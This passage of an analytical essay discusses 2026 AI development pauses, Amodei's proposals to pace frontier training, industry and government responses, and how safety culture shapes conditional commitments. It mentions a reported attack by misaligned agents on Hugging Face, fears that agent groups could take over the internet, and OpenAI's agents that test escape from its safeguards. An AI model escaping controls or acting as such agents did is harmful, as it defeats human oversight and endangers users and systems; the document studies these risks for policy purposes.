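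Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones. Staff may still use it for safety and security research during that time if they have confirmed that it is safe to use internally. The wait gives people some time to study a model before using it to build its successor. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

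Olle Häggström finds a 14-day wait absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude follow once AI begins to improve itself. Six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total about 12 to 18 months, close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk. These totals are upper limits on the delay, because older models can continue capability research during each wait. Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment and says Anthropic may lengthen it.

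### Did stopping lower the risk?

Two close rivals stopped valuable work in the same few months, which shows that competition does not make every pause impossible. OpenAI said its September pause had a "real competitive cost". But OpenAI's training pauses lasted weeks at most, and the longest stoppage of training, at Anthropic, is still under way. Nobody has yet tested whether a developer would stop for a year, or while a rival was overtaking it.

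No one knows whether the pauses made accidents less likely. A training run cannot cause an accident while it is stopped, but that benefit ends when the run restarts unless the developer has fixed something. To measure a lasting effect, researchers would need to know how many accidents the same company would have had without the pause. Comparing it with a rival that did not pause is a poor substitute, because the rival has different models and may report fewer of its accidents.

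The timing of OpenAI's next incident is only weak evidence that the August pauses failed. Suppose that, without the pauses, incidents of this kind would have happened at random once every 60 days on average. The chance of at least one in the 23 days after 28 August would then have been 32% if the pauses changed nothing and 17% if they halved the rate. An incident was therefore less than twice as likely if the pauses had failed. Better monitoring after the breach could also have revealed an incident that OpenAI would have missed in June.

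Developers could produce better evidence with little extra work. OpenAI already has agents that try to escape from its systems. It could run the same agents, with the same time and computing power, against the old and new safeguards and publish how often they succeed. It could also introduce a new safeguard on some groups of computers before others and compare the results. Either method would show whether a pause had improved the safeguards or only caused a delay, though not how likely a catastrophe is.

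### The argument over pace

By September, staff at the companies were asking for more than isolated pauses. Their letter, *Pacing The Frontier*, asks the US government to help create the means to slow AI development, without specifying when to use them.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and called for slower progress in capabilities now. His reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He worried, without offering a calculation, that in six to 12 months such a group could be able to take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

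Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares learning from those early models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that current models show many of the faults that matter, so researchers could now use extra time well. This answers the fear that a pause would leave safety researchers with nothing useful to study, but it depends on his judgement that lessons from today's models will apply to later ones.

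He proposed three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, as some banks do for bank supervisors. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development. They would need government help to do this because some agreements between rivals raise legal problems. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

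The replies ranged from agreement to outright refusal:

- Sam Altman agreed that developers need to pace the frontier, and said it had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators.
- Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, expressed support, as Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports. Elon Musk of xAI wrote only that Amodei was right.
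- Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model.
- President Trump said no, on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto adds that China's leadership dismissed the proposal as a Cold War tactic.

Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Both backed the general idea, and Altman accepted the step that limits a company's speed least. Meta's delay partly supports Zuckerberg's position by showing that a company can act without an agreement. But that delay does not address hazards at other companies, and competition makes it harder for any one developer to wait for long.

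On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it morally binding. These measures could improve how a company handles warnings, but none limits how fast it trains models. On the day of the signing, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

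Evaluators are meant to check whether developers keep their promises about pace. Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and practices. But thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the developers have not given the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their trade secrets. An evaluator could settle the dispute over Anthropic's November date by looking at the training schedule, but not if it saw only material the company selected.

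In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed turning his ideas into law. Developers would have to assess risks before training a new leading model, before using it internally, and before releasing it. Authorities could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. He still called a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included every country. If he would, the disagreement is mainly about verification. Otherwise, it is about whether AI's benefits justify the remaining risk, which better verification would not settle.

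OpenAI's position had moved in a similar direction. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that in September the company opposed letting AI improve itself without human involvement "unless and until it can be done safely". In November Altman and Brockman said OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. Leading companies may favour common rules partly because these would hold back their challengers, so the details of the rules need examining, but the companies' safety concerns could still be valid.

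### Who decides that a condition is met

A conditional commitment still depends on safety culture, because people have to interpret its conditions. People at Anthropic must judge whether safety progress is satisfactory and whether a lead is significant, while people at OpenAI must judge whether they are confident in the new safeguards. Two companies with identical policies could therefore behave very differently if one treats a doubtful result as a reason to wait and the other keeps testing until the result improves.

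NASA had a rule of this kind before Challenger, a launch constraint that Lawrence Mulloy waived six times. The rule was clear enough, but Mulloy was also responsible for keeping the boosters on schedule. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that it could not build AI safely, but thezvi doubts that the company would recognise when to stop. Amodei does not specify in the promise what evidence would change his mind.

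Written assessments have the same weakness. thezvi expects that a company determined to game a required risk report could do so, and values such reports mainly when their writers respect their purpose. Amodei proposes an outside authority with the power to block a model, which would depend less on the developer's good faith. But it would still rely on the developer's staff to report problems that the authority's tests missed, and the 737 MAX shows that a regulator can come to trust a company too much.

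Rules can also make a weak safety culture less dangerous by making it easier for individuals to act safely. Under OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for its most severe alerts, on-call staff need less courage to stop a test because they no longer have to argue that odd behaviour justifies stopping. Managers could undo that benefit by reclassifying the alerts as less severe after the first few false alarms.
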